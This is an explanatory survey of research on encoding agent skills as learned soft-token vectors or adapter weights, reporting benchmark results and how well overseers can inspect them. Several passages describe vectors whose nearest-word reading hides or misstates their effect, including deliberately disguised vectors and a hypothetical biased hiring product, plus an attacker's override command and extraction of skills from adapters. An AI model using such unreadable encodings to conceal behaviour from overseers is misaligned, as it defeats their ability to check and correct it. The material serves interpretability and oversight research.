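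## How is a skill turned into learned input vectors?

Code suits the steps that a developer can specify in advance. Soft tokens, which are learned vectors (lists of numbers) that take the place of words in a prompt, can also replace the parts of a skill that need judgement, because the language model still carries out the skill.

### Inputs that match no word

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with "refund" at (2, 1) and "return" at (3, 1). The point (2.4, 1.3) is nearest to "refund" but isn't in the model's table. The model can still multiply and add these numbers as it would any others, if the harness skips the lookup and passes them in directly. Real embeddings are much longer, with 896 numbers each in one small Qwen model.

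Training works because a model's output changes smoothly as its input numbers change. For each number, software calculates whether a slight increase would make the right answer more or less likely. It then moves every number a little in the helpful direction and repeats the process. Words don't allow such small steps, since there is no series of words leading gradually from "refund" to "return". The finished vectors therefore almost never match those of actual words.

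### SoftSkill step by step

SoftSkill, the method that Tao and colleagues developed, starts from the text of a skill and adds a learned change:

p = p₀ + Δp

Here p₀ is the sequence of embeddings for the skill's text, and Δp is the change to them. Δp is zero before training, so the model receives ordinary words. Training adjusts only Δp, not the model's weights.

By default, p₀ contains only the beginning of the text, which is the first 32 tokens in the main experiments. The vectors can pick up later steps only from training examples, which are correct answers for question answering and records of successful runs by GPT-5.5 for agents. In the firm's case, the first 32 tokens might cover refunds and regional totals, and the vectors would have to learn the 10 per cent rule from old reports. If staff had been pointing out every change above 8 per cent, the vectors would encode an 8 per cent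 threshold even though SKILL.md still gave 10.

Training looks for the Δp that makes this loss as small as possible:

L(Δp) = average of −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, p₀ + Δp)

The average is over the training examples. In each one, x is the task, y is the correct output and yₜ is its token at position t. The model should give a high probability to each correct token, given the task, the vectors and the correct tokens before it. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21.

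A low loss shows only that the model can imitate the examples. SoftSkill therefore saves the vectors after each of three passes through the examples, tests every version on held-out tasks and keeps the highest-scoring one. In one ALFWorld trial, the model was given the teacher's reasoning before each action during training but not during the test. Its loss on the actions fell almost to zero, yet it never completed more than 7 of 18 held-out games.

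Finally, the harness inserts the vectors where the skill's text would have gone. On a mathematics test, accuracy was 64.5 per cent with the vectors in this position and 50.0 per cent with them at the start of the prompt. The harness needs access to the model's embeddings, so the method suits models a firm runs itself better than commercial services that accept only text.

### Where the vectors helped and where they did harm

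The table compares SoftSkill with text optimised by SkillOpt. SearchQA contains questions about retrieved passages, LiveMath contains mathematics problems, DocVQA contains questions about document images, and OfficeQA contains questions about office files. The first three rows use 32 vectors with a 4-billion-weight model. The other rows use a 35-billion-weight model, with 32 vectors for OfficeQA, 8 for spreadsheets and one per token of the skill for ALFWorld.

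| Test | No skill | Optimised text | SoftSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 68.1% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| LiveMath | 22.4% | 52.0% | 64.5% |
| DocVQA | 86.9% | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| OfficeQA | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 39.6% | 52.5% | 28.2% |
| ALFWorld | 57.5% | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The LiveMath result is impressive but hard to interpret. The model's output averaged 4,422 tokens per problem with the written skill and 6 with the vectors, because the training examples contained answers without working. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate learning a procedure from learning the form of answer a test expects. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the 52.0 per cent comes from SkillOpt's developers and the same skill text scored only 37.1 per cent when Tao and colleagues ran it. Whatever caused the gain, an overseer who used to read the model's working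 would lose it along with the skill's text.

On spreadsheet tasks, the vectors did worse than no skill. Starting from the whole text instead of its first few tokens didn't fix this. Training then lowered the test score from 52.5 to 35.7 per cent, even though the held-out score doubled from 18.8 to 37.5 per cent. The held-out scores are consistent with 3 and 6 successes in 16 tasks, and 16 tasks are too few to choose a version reliably.

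Vectors are also tied to the model they were trained for. To move them between models, Tao and colleagues expressed each one as a weighted mixture of words and rebuilt the mixture from the other model's embeddings. The 4-billion-parameter model's DocVQA vectors worked well in the larger model, but its LiveMath vectors lowered the larger model's accuracy to 15.3 per cent, half its score with no skill.

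A separate ALFWorld study on the smaller model tested training without compression. It used 2,806 vectors, one for every token of the skill, and the harness made the model name each action without reasoning first. With the skill's original text, the model completed 44 of 134 games. With vectors trained on 294 decisions from GPT-5.5's successful runs, it completed 91, and the median game length fell from 50 steps, the limit, to 8. When the task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp, the model using the text switched on the lamp and kept trying to examine a mug it had never picked up. With the trained vectors, it picked up the mug first and finished in three steps.

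But the same model completed about 89 games with the untrained text when it could write freely before acting. Training may therefore have mostly made up for the ban on reasoning, and the study doesn't show that vectors are better than text in ordinary use.

### The nearest-word test

Tao and colleagues looked up the nearest word to each of the 2,806 soft tokens in the ALFWorld study, which is the obvious way to read them. Every token had the same nearest word as before training. An overseer who used this method would recover the original skill word for word and find nothing to explain the 47 additional games.

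The researchers then replaced the trained vectors with those nearest words and ran the games again. They also tried half of the learned change, and a random change of the same size.

| Input to the model | Games completed, out of 134 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 44 |
| Trained vectors | 91 |
| Original text plus half the learned change | 87 |
| Original text plus a random change of equal size | 49 |
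| Nearest words to the trained vectors | 44 |

The last result follows from the lookup, because the nearest words were the original text. Rounding to the nearest word removes the small differences that produced the whole gain. The learned change was only about 11 per cent as large as the original embeddings, but its direction mattered, since a random change of that size did little.

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and this model has 32. In another run of the games, the trained vectors led to 94 successes. When the researchers restored the untrained state at the skill's positions in the first eight layers, the number fell to 38. Doing the same in the last eight layers lowered it only to 90, evidently because the effect had already reached the rest of the computation by that point.

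### Vectors that read as a different task

In the ALFWorld study, the nearest words at least described the right task, because training had started from them. They need not even do that. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *PROMPT WAYWARDNESS*, deliberately trained vectors to do one task while their nearest words described another. They used GPT-2, an early language model, and added a penalty to the usual loss:

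total loss = task loss + γ × distance from a chosen text

The number γ sets how strongly training pulls the vectors towards the text. The researchers tried 62 texts on each of five classification tasks. About half the texts were instructions for unrelated tasks, and the rest were random passages, including computer code. One set of vectors sorted news stories by topic with 89.2 per cent accuracy. The words nearest to these vectors formed an instruction to combine two facts and write what follows from them.

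Average accuracy on the five tasks was only 0.6 to 2.3 per cent lower than with unrestricted vectors of the same length. The average loss was about 1.5 per cent whether the text described the task correctly or was irrelevant to it. Vectors whose nearest words make sense are therefore no more likely to work well.

Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons why this is possible. First, each word is the nearest one to infinitely many points, just as "refund" was the nearest word to both (2.4, 1.3) and (2.3, 1.2). Second, a model with many layers can turn a small difference between two such points into a large difference in output. The ALFWorld measurements fit this explanation, since the gap between the trained and untrained internal states more than doubled from the early layers to the late ones.

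The researchers warn that a company could sell vectors for ranking job applications, show customers a harmless reading of them, and conceal that the vectors disadvantage a minority. The ALFWorld result suggests that a reading can be misleading without anyone intending it. Ordinary training changed what the agent did, but the words nearest to the vectors were still the old text.

Neither study shows that nearest words are always wrong. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained vectors for models that process images and text, and replacing each vector with its nearest word or image patch kept most of the improvement. The ALFWorld analysis covers one trained skill on one model, and the 2021 study used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. However, the loss of accuracy in the 2021 study shrank from 1.2 per cent for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 per cent for the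 largest, so there is little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

An overseer can check a nearest-word reading of the vectors by replacing them with those words and comparing the model's behavior. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) turns this comparison into a measure of faithfulness, which is perfect when the vectors are themselves words. A failed check rules out only the nearest-word reading, and other methods, such as the trained translator in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), might still succeed.

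An operator can test learned vectors even though nobody can read them. If p₀ contains the whole skill, the operator can set Δp to zero and compare the agent's behaviour with and without the learned change. In the ALFWorld study, 48 games changed from failure to success in this comparison, and one changed from success to failure. In that game, the agent had to find two CDs and put them in a safe. The firm could rerun old spreadsheets in the same way to learn which reports had changed, but it would not learn what rule had produced the change.

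### Training only where the skill matters

SoftSkill may have done poorly on spreadsheets because it was trained to imitate entire successful runs. Most of a successful run consists of things the model would have done anyway, and training on all of it can disturb behaviour that was already good. *Robust Soft Skill Adaptation via Behavioral Localization in Tool-Using Agents* therefore looks for the positions where the written skill makes a difference.

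The method goes through a successful run token by token and computes the model's predictions with the skill's text and without it. The gain at position t is

Gₜ = log P(yₜ with the skill) − log P(yₜ without it)

Suppose the firm's agent is writing code to total the sales. Where the code should filter out refunds, SKILL.md might raise the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.8, a gain of 2.08 in natural log probability. At a routine line that opens the file, it might raise the probability from 0.95 to 0.97, a gain of 0.02. The method multiplies each gain by a measure of how far the whole set of predictions shifted, and selects the top 10 per cent of positions by this score. These positions held 96 per cent of the total positive gain.

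At the selected positions, training makes the model with the vectors reproduce the predictions it made with the text. At other positions, training keeps the model's behaviour close to what it is without any skill. The table gives success rates on spreadsheet tasks with eight vectors.

| | One set of vectors for 280 tasks | A separate set for each of 61 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 34.6% | 42.6% |
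| Written skill | 42.1% | 52.5% |
| SoftSkill | 30.4% | 45.9% |
| Selected positions only | 36.8% | 57.4% |

SoftSkill again did worse than no skill when one set of vectors was used for every task. Selecting positions raised it above no skill, but only by six tasks out of 280, and the written skill still did better. With separate sets of vectors, SoftSkill beat the written skill by three tasks out of 61. There were also 61 successful training runs, so the researchers probably tested each set of vectors on the task it was trained on, which would be much easier than testing it on a new spreadsheet.

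The comparison of predictions may be as useful as the vectors. Before anyone converts a readable skill to vectors, an overseer could use the comparison to find where the text changes the model's choices and which rules seem to have no effect.

### Skills as new words

Some skills need to work together, but vectors trained for one task rarely combine well. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) train vectors as new entries in the model's vocabulary. A prompt might read "Sort these numbers using ⟨SORT⟩", where ⟨SORT⟩ stands for a series of learned vectors. The model's weights stay fixed. Every training example needs the new skill, often combined with skills the model already has, so that the vectors encode the skill rather than one complete task.

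Ordinary words can already work like this. The researchers gave several models examples of XOR, an operation that outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Adding the word "XOR" improved accuracy more than adding a written definition. "XNOR", the much rarer name for the opposite operation, didn't help, presumably because the models hadn't seen it often enough in training.

For the main test, the researchers taught a small model seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each. They then trained 20 vectors for each of two more operations. SHIFT moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247, and INV-POL replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, so 472 becomes 101. When the model had to combine a new operation with one left out of the vectors' training, it gave the right answer 72 per cent of the time on average for SHIFT and 85 per cent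 for INV-POL. Ordinary soft tokens at the start of the prompt did less well, and adapters did worst.

The model could also apply SHIFT and INV-POL together, although the researchers had trained them separately. It was more accurate this way than with up to 100 worked examples of each operation in its prompt. In a more natural test, a Llama model with 3 billion weights used two separately learned forms of argument in one short text. The prompts in that test still included a definition and an example of each form, so the vectors supplemented written instructions.

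With more than 20 vectors per skill, accuracy on familiar combinations stayed high but accuracy on new ones fell. Berthon and colleagues suggest that a small number of vectors forces training to find something general. They acknowledge that the skills they used are unusually easy to define, and it is unclear how to collect examples that isolate a skill such as explaining a fall in sales.

When a skill is stored as a new word, an overseer can see from the prompt which skill the agent is using and what it is applied to, but not how the skill works. An unlabelled block of vectors shows less. The name ⟨SORT⟩ is only a label that a developer chose, so someone has to test whether the vectors make the agent sort.

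### CodeSkill: vectors that change during a task

The vectors in SoftSkill stay the same throughout a task. Skill-Pro proposed latent control policies that would guide an agent's actions as a task unfolds. The closest system to such a policy is the one Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built in *CodeSkill* for agents that repair software.

A language model summarises past runs, including failures, as text at three levels: the overall strategy, the current subtask and the details of a single step. For a failed run, the summary describes the mistake, the evidence for it and a better choice. A small network then turns each summary into a range of plausible values for a set of latent numbers. During training, another network infers the latent numbers from the run itself, and a penalty keeps them close to the values derived from the text.

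At each step, the system decides whether to start a new subtask:

zₜ = a new set of numbers if bₜ = 1, or zₜ₋₁ if bₜ = 0

Here zₜ is the latent subtask skill and bₜ is the decision to switch. Signals from running the code, such as a new error message, strongly influence that decision. Skill-Pro instead prompts the model to judge whether a skill has finished. CodeSkill then converts the numbers for all three levels into 16 soft tokens and places them before the record of the task so far. The model writes its next action as ordinary text or code, so skill execution isn't fully separate from language generation in the way Skill-Pro's developers had imagined.

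Training also uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent when its repair works. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, CodeSkill raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-30B from 37.7 to 58.7 per cent. The best ordinary reinforcement learning method reached 49.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues describe the language model as frozen, but they also train an adapter on it, so the whole gain over the original model can't be attributed to the vectors alone.

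A more direct comparison replaced the latent skills with written ones while keeping the number of trainable values and the length of the prompt the same. On a 32-billion-parameter model, success on SWE-bench Verified was 76.2 per cent with latent skills and 69.5 per cent with written ones. Reinforcement learning with no skills reached 71.0 per cent, so the written skills seem to have been a weak baseline. Parts of the paper also need cautious reading. Its analysis of the skill library, for example, still has a placeholder where the name of the embedding software should be.

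Someone overseeing CodeSkill could read the written summaries and log each switch between subtasks. This would give a rough outline of a run, showing, for example, that the agent changed approach after an error. But the learned vectors only start from these summaries. Training keeps the vectors close to the summaries without making the two equivalent, and in the ALFWorld study, a change too small to alter any vector's nearest word doubled the agent's success.

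## How is a skill moved into a model's weights?

Unlike soft tokens, a skill in the weights takes up no space in the prompt. Developers can either make a separate adapter for each skill and mount it only for tasks that need it, or train the whole model until it performs the skill unaided. If the firm finds a mistake in its monthly-report procedure, it can remove an adapter at once, but it can't immediately remove a procedure merged into the whole model.

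### A network that writes adapters

Developers usually make an adapter by training it on examples of one task. *LatentSkill* uses a second neural network instead. This network reads the text of a skill once and outputs an adapter for it. (The paper calls the network a skill compiler, although it produces weights and not code.) For a skill s, each matrix W that the adapter changes becomes

W′ = W + (α/r)BₛAₛ

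This is the ordinary LoRA formula, except that the thin matrices Bₛ and Aₛ come directly from the skill's text.

The network learned to turn text into useful adapters in two stages, while the agent's own model, Qwen3-8B, stayed fixed. In the first stage, the network received about 171,000 skill files from GitHub and produced an adapter for each. The model, with that adapter mounted, then had to write out the file on request. Sometimes the network received only the beginning of a file, and the model still had to write the whole file. The model never received the file, so any information about the file's particular contents had to come through the adapter.

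A model that can recite a procedure can't necessarily carry it out, so the second stage used 737 successful runs by a teacher agent, 237 from ALFWorld's household tasks and 500 from questions that required searching. The network generated an adapter from the matching skill, and the model using that adapter had to produce the teacher's output at every step. Each run used the same adapter from start to finish, so the adapter had to be useful throughout the task.

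### How well did the adapters work?

The table gives success rates on ALFWorld. Seen tasks take place in rooms that also occur in the training tasks, and unseen tasks take place in new rooms. A strength of 1 means the model receives the change exactly as the network produced it.

| | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Skill text in the prompt | 52.9% | 56.0% |
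| Adapter, strength 0.6 | 74.3% | 69.4% |
| Adapter, strength 1.0 | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Adapter, strength 1.2 | 22.9% | 8.2% |

With the adapters at a strength of 0.6, the agent solved 30 more of the 140 seen tasks and 18 more of the 134 unseen ones than it did with the text, and its prompts were about 64 per cent shorter. This strength was the best of nine tried on the seen tasks, so the 74.3 per cent success rate there is slightly inflated, but the agent also did better with the adapters at full strength than with the text.

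Above full strength, the agent performed far worse than it did with no skill. If an adapter adds 0.10 to a weight of 0.50 at strength 1, the weight becomes 0.56 at strength 0.6 and 0.62 at strength 1.2. Small excesses like the 0.02 added beyond full strength, across millions of weights, caused the drop in performance. The best strength also varied between tasks. On the unseen tasks, raising the strength from 0.6 to 0.8 increased success at placing two objects from 71 to 88 per cent, but reduced success at cooling an object from 81 to 38 per cent.

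The test covered only the eight skills used in the second stage of training. A fixed rule matched each task to its skill, so the agent always had the right adapter. With a real library, the harness would sometimes choose the wrong one.

The comparison with text is also uneven, because the network had learned from 737 runs and the model reading the text had not. The search questions suggest that this matters, since practically all of the improvement was on the two collections, out of seven, that had supplied training questions. On those two, the agent answered 37.9 per cent correctly with adapters and 28.7 per cent with text. On the other five, weighted by the number of questions, it answered 34.5 per cent correctly with adapters and 34.4 per cent with text.

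In the newer *Parametric Skills*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network on far more data, consisting of about 101,000 skills and examples of agents using skills in many fields. Qwen3-8B solved 93.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks with the network's adapters, compared with 75.9 per cent when the skills were supplied as text. That text result is higher than any result LatentSkill's adapters achieved with the same model, presumably because the prompts and skills differed, so figures from the two papers can't be compared directly. On SkillEval, a broader test whose tasks need up to three skills, the adapters beat text by 6.4 points for Qwen3-8B, but by only 0.04 and 2.2 points for two newer models.

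### Training each adapter separately

In *Skill-to-LoRA*, Zhang and Qi (2026) make adapters without a second network. A language model reads SKILL.md and generates requests that the skill would help with, then answers them with SKILL.md in its context. Training adjusts an adapter until the model gives similar answers from the request alone. In the main setup, each skill had 64 examples and its adapter took up about 24 megabytes.

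The adapter learns only from these answers and never has to reproduce the document, so it may miss a rule that no example involves. If the invented requests for the monthly report all came with tidy spreadsheets, the adapter might not learn what to do when a region has no sales. Zhang and Qi acknowledge that their adapters may lose rare cases.

In a test of 21 programming skills on 210 tasks, Qwen3.6-27B solved 65 tasks with the adapters, 59 with no skill and 54 with the skill text. The six-task difference between the adapters and no skill could easily be chance. The skill text was also an oddly weak baseline. It did worse than no skill, even though the 21 skills included all seven that had improved results in the original benchmark and the other 14 had made no difference there.

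The adapters used only 6.6 per cent fewer tokens per step than the skill text. A programming agent's context probably consists mostly of code and earlier output, so removing the skill text saves little. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the skill made up well over half of a short prompt.

Zhang and Qi also deliberately gave the agent the wrong adapters. On a subset of the tasks, it succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time with the right adapter, 36.7 per cent with the most similar wrong one and 35.6 per cent with the least similar. They present this as robustness to a badly chosen skill. It also makes the gains harder to attribute to particular skills, because the least similar adapter did better than no skill and exactly as well as the right skill given as text. Training on any of the skills seems to have helped with this kind of work in general, and the right skill added about ten points more. In another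 test on six skills, separate adapters did better every time than one adapter trained on pooled examples, which is more evidence that part of the gain is specific to the skill.

LatentSkill's results show the same mixture. ALFWorld has 31 test tasks in which the agent must examine an object under a lamp. The agent completed 16 of them with no adapter, 21 with the adapter for examining objects, and 19 with the adapter for picking things up and putting them elsewhere.

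### Do weights expose less of a skill?

*LatentSkill* tests its claim about exposure by asking the model to reproduce the skill's content during a task. Success on the seen ALFWorld tasks fell by 4.3 percentage points both with adapters (from 74.3 to 70.0 per cent) and with text (from 52.9 to 48.6 per cent). These scores measure how much the request disturbed the agent's work, not how much of the skill the agent revealed, since it could recite the whole skill and still complete the task. The appendix on these tests adds further task scores but no measure of leaked text.

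The claim therefore rests on the fact that a model can't copy text out of its prompt if the text isn't there. But the first stage of training taught the model to write out the source document when the adapter was mounted, which is what someone trying to extract the text needs it to do. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) recovered about 40 per cent of the key instructions from adapters that LatentSkill's network had produced. Adapters made by Zhang and Qi's method were never trained to reproduce their source, so they should reveal less.

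There is better evidence that adapters give partial protection against malicious instructions. When the prompt ended with an attacker's command to override the agent's orders, success on ALFWorld fell from 52.9 to 8.6 per cent with text and from 74.3 to 38.6 per cent with adapters.

### Withdrawing the text during training

If instructions are always in a model's context, training does little to build them into its weights. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes the instructions gradually during reinforcement learning, which here changes the model's own weights.

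Training has several stages of equal length, with a limit on the number of skill files in each. With N files and S stages, the limit in stage s is

M(s) = N × (S − s) / (S − 1), rounded up

ALFWorld had six files and three stages, so the limits were six, three and zero. Before the last stage, the system tested every ten training steps whether each file still improved the model's results on matching tasks. It dropped files that didn't help and, if too many remained, kept only the most helpful ones.

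At first the skill files made little difference, because the model was poor at following them. They helped more as it learned to use them, then their benefit shrank towards zero as it learned to do the tasks without them. At the end of training, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded on 87.9 per cent of ALFWorld tasks without the skill files and 86.3 per cent with them.

This result depended on the schedule. When the limit stayed at six files throughout training, removing the text afterwards lowered success by 13.3 points. When the system chose files at random instead of by their benefit, success fell from 76.6 per cent with the text to 62.9 per cent without it. Training with skills evidently does not, by itself, make a model independent of them.

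It is less clear how much the final model learned from the files. The untrained model scored 17.6 per cent, while AgentOCR, the most similar method without skills, reached 78.2 per cent through reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice, and the skills can account for roughly the last ten points. SKILL0's advantage over keeping skills in the prompt also disappeared with a larger model. At 7 billion weights, SKILL0 scored 89.8 per cent on ALFWorld, and SkillRL, which keeps its skills in the prompt, scored 89.9. On search questions, SkillRL scored 47.1 per cent and SKILL0 44.4.

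The smaller SKILL0 model used about 380 tokens per step on ALFWorld, compared with 2,210 for SkillRL. Much of that difference comes from a separate technique that turns the agent's history into a compressed image, and AgentOCR also used 380 tokens. WebShop, a simulated online shop, provides a fairer comparison, because the same trained model used 940 tokens per step with its skills and 490 without them.

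### Skills that exist only during training

SKILL0 starts with a finished set of skill files, whereas in *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) the model writes new skills for each training task and discards them afterwards. It first makes four attempts without a skill, then writes four candidate skills from the records of these attempts. If the best candidate seems likely to help, the model makes four more attempts with it. Reinforcement learning then uses all eight attempts.

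To choose a candidate, the system rescores the first four attempts, much as Skill-Pro's gate rescores old runs. For each attempt, d is the average change in the log probability of the agent's tokens when the candidate is in the prompt. If some attempts succeeded and others failed, the candidate's score is

U = ½ × (average d for successes) − ½ × (average d for failures)

For example, if a candidate raises the log probability by 0.04 on average in the successes and by 0.01 in the failures, its score is 0.015 and the agent uses it. A skill that changes nothing scores exactly zero, so a threshold of zero makes sense here, as it did not in Skill-Pro. When the agent ignored the threshold and always used the top candidate, its final success rate on ALFWorld fell from 94.8 to 85.8 per cent.

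Zhong and colleagues test the finished model, a version of Qwen3-8B, with no skill text. The table separates two possible benefits of the skills.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without skills | 85.6% | 36.5% |
| The model writes skills but never uses them | 90.3% | 41.5% |
| The model writes skills and uses the promising ones | 94.8% | 45.1% |

About half of the gain remained when the model never followed the skills it wrote. Learning to write useful advice about a task seems to have improved the model's performance directly. The rest, 4.5 points on ALFWorld and 3.6 on WebShop, is the best estimate of how much following the skills helped.

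Removing the skill text is a good way to test whether a model still depends on it. Evolving-RL, another method that trains a model alongside skills, scored 41.8 per cent on WebShop with its skills and 27.7 per cent without them. On ALFWorld, it scored slightly higher without them, at 77.0 per cent compared with 74.8 per cent. The test is informative only for tasks where the skills were helping.

Zhong and colleagues also took training tasks on which skills had helped early in training and tested the model on them again later, without skills. Success rates rose by between 16.6 and 65.0 percentage points across four benchmarks. They regard this as evidence that the skills had moved into the weights. But the model would probably have improved on these tasks with more practice anyway, particularly since it had room to improve on them. A better test would also run the same tasks on a model trained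 for equally long without skills.

### Removable and merged skills compared

| | Separate adapter | Merged into the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Unmount it | Return to an earlier copy of the model, or retrain |
| Editing | Make a new adapter for that skill | Train the whole model further |
| Combination | Add adapters together, with a risk of conflict | Practise the skills together |
| Interference | Only while mounted | Possible on any task |
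| Attribution | Switch it off or swap it, then compare | Compare with a model trained without the skill |

The firm could remove a merged report skill by returning to a copy of the model saved before training, but it would lose everything else the model had learned since.

LatentSkill makes editing quick because its network can turn a corrected SKILL.md into a new adapter without training. But correcting one line may also change how the adapter handles the rest of the skill. Rewording the skills without changing their meaning lowered success on the seen ALFWorld tasks from 74.3 to 67.9 per cent. If the firm raised its threshold for flagging sales from 10 to 20 per cent, it would have to test the whole report again. With Skill-to-LoRA, it would also have to generate new examples and retrain the adapter.

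Adding two adapters together applies any content they share twice. The ALFWorld skills for examining objects and for picking them up, for example, contain the same general advice and the same list of common mistakes. In one task, the agent with both adapters found a keychain twice but never picked it up, while with the examining adapter alone it finished in five steps. The researchers then made separate adapters for the shared and specific parts and added each once. With these, the agent completed 25 of the 31 examining tasks, compared with 20 using plain addition and 21 using the examining adapter alone. But it completed 26 with just the examining adapter at half strength, so merging has no clear advantage yet.

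A merged model avoids this problem if it has practised the skills together, and the harness no longer has to choose one. SKILL0's model handles all six kinds of ALFWorld task with the same weights. The drawback is that a change made for one task can affect any other. Lu and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues tested their models only on the kinds of task they trained on and close relatives, so they didn't measure damage to unrelated abilities. Even the close relatives were much harder. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school experiments, SkillScaffold solved 96.2 per cent of new tasks of familiar types but 48.8 per cent of tasks of related types it hadn't practised. Reinforcement learning without skills had a similar gap, at 92.6 and 43.6 per cent.

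For an overseer, the largest difference is in attribution, or working out whether a skill caused a result. The firm can switch an adapter off and rerun October's spreadsheet. It can also swap in another skill's adapter to check whether the effect is specific to the skill, since wrong adapters can help too. A merged skill can't be switched off, so the firm would have to train a second model without it, with a complete training run for each skill it wanted to check. Training also varies from run to run, so one comparison might not be conclusive.

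An adapter offers these advantages only if it holds a single skill. *Parametric Skills* also describes a "global" adapter that accumulates skills as the agent works. Whenever the agent solves a task, the system summarises the run as a skill, turns the skill into an adapter and merges that adapter into the global one by weighted average. An operator can remove the whole global adapter, but removing one skill would mean rebuilding the global adapter from the other skills, which would be possible only if the operator had kept them.

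### Which of these is implicit memory?

Lu and colleagues cite Anderson's account of human skill as a parallel, and the comparison is fair. SKILL0's model first follows written instructions and, after practice, acts without them. Anderson's geometry student similarly stopped reciting the side-angle-side rule after a few problems. A merged skill, like a person's, is also always present and hard to unlearn.

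An adapter is implicit in a narrower sense. It directly changes what the model does, without the agent consulting a statement of the procedure. But the harness controls when the adapter is mounted, and the firm can copy or delete it in seconds. LatentSkill's network can produce an adapter for a new skill from a description, without practice, whereas people can't learn to ride a bicycle by reading a manual. Skill-to-LoRA is closer to human learning because its adapters come from worked examples. Of the two routes, merging is therefore closer to human implicit memory.

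Even that match is incomplete. Unlike most cyclists, a language model that has trained with a skill file and succeeds without it might still be able to describe the skill accurately. The firm could test this by asking the trained model how it treats refunds, then comparing its answer with how it handles a spreadsheet that contains some.

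## Can a latent skill still be inspected?

The simplest way to inspect a skill in a model's weights is to ask the model to describe it, but a model can perform worse with that description than with none. Swadha and colleagues trained an adapter that let a small model win 81 per cent of a set of ALFWorld games. They asked the model, with the adapter mounted, to write down its skill, then gave that text to the same model without the adapter. The model without the adapter won 15 per cent of the games with the text and 25 per cent without it.

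An overseer therefore needs either a better translation of the skill or a way to check the skill without translating it. If the operator has kept the source skill, the overseer can read that instead, but someone has to test whether it still matches what the agent does.

### Recovering the document from an adapter

Swadha and colleagues tried to recover the text of 37 skills from adapters that LatentSkill's network had produced. Two of their methods read the adapter's numbers without running it. The first trains a network to turn the numbers into vectors, which a language model uses to write a document. The second finds the words in the model's vocabulary that the adapter's changes point towards, looks up similar instructions in other skills, and gives both to a language model.

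The Executing Writer runs the adapter instead. The researchers mount the skill's adapter on its usual model, add a second adapter and tell the model to write the SKILL.md document. They train only the second adapter, on about 11,000 skills, until the model can write out whichever skill the first adapter holds. In one version, the prompt also includes the words and similar instructions that the researchers found using the weights.

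To score a recovered document, a judge model compares it with a fixed list of the original's key instructions. It decides whether the document states each instruction fully, partly or not at all, or contradicts it:

coverage = (number stated fully + ½ × number stated partly) / total number

If a skill has ten key instructions, and the recovered document states three fully and two partly, its coverage is 40 per cent, because partly stated instructions count as half. The researchers also ran the methods with another skill's adapter. If coverage stays the same with the wrong adapter, the method isn't getting its information from the adapter.

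| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors from the weights | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Words and similar instructions from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Executing Writer, with words and similar instructions | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The learned vectors didn't improve the document, which was just as good with the wrong adapter. Running the adapter worked much better than reading its numbers. The two versions of the Executing Writer used adapters from different stages of LatentSkill's training, so the difference in their results doesn't measure how much the extra text helped.

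Even the better version missed more than half of the instructions, and about 39 per cent of the statements in its documents had no support in the original. One recovered skill, for choosing between animation tools, contained an invented second tier of rules. The scores also depend on the judge. A second judge model put the Executing Writer's coverage at about 60 per cent, but it often counted instructions as covered when they were not. In one case it accepted "cherry-pick supporting data" as a statement of the rule "avoid cherry-picking", although an overseer who trusted that recovered document would have believed the opposite of the real instruction.

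### Adapters that never stored the text

These results overstate how well the method works, because LatentSkill's network had learned to generate adapters that reproduce their source documents. The Executing Writer recovered up to 93 per cent of the prose from adapters that Swadha and colleagues trained only to reproduce a skill's text.

The researchers then made adapters for 41 skills by training on answers alone, as Skill-to-LoRA does. The Executing Writer recovered only 1 to 2 per cent of the instructions from these adapters. It scored about 8 per cent with the wrong adapter, probably because these documents share standard phrases. Yet the adapters did hold the skills, because using them without any text gave the model 47 to 58 per cent of the benefit it got from the original document. The recovered documents gave it practically no benefit.

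Part of the problem was that the Executing Writer had trained only on adapters that stored their text, but a version trained on 45 answer-based adapters still recovered only about 7 per cent. For a skill on architecture diagrams, it wrote "AI Assistant for Code Review and Documentation".

For such adapters, the researchers also tried an agent that needs no special training. A Claude model runs the original and adapted models on the same tasks, looks for steps where they act differently, and writes a skill from the differences. On ALFWorld, these skills raised the original model's success rate from 25 to 58 per cent, a gain more than half as large as the adapter's.

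That success doesn't prove that the agent worked out what the adapter does. When it studied an adapter for a different task, its skills still reached 52 per cent, because a capable model can write good advice on household tasks by itself. In a longer version, a stronger Claude model revised its skill over five rounds after seeing the results, and reached 65 per cent with the adapter and 67 per cent without it.

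The adapter mattered when its behaviour was impossible to guess. One adapter turned commands for Docker, a system for packaging software, into configuration files with arbitrary conventions, such as a fixed project name. Skills that the agent wrote from this adapter produced exactly the right file 21 per cent of the time, while skills from a wrong adapter never did. The researchers also gave each of two ALFWorld adapters a pointless habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent wrote down the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never wrote down the wrong one.

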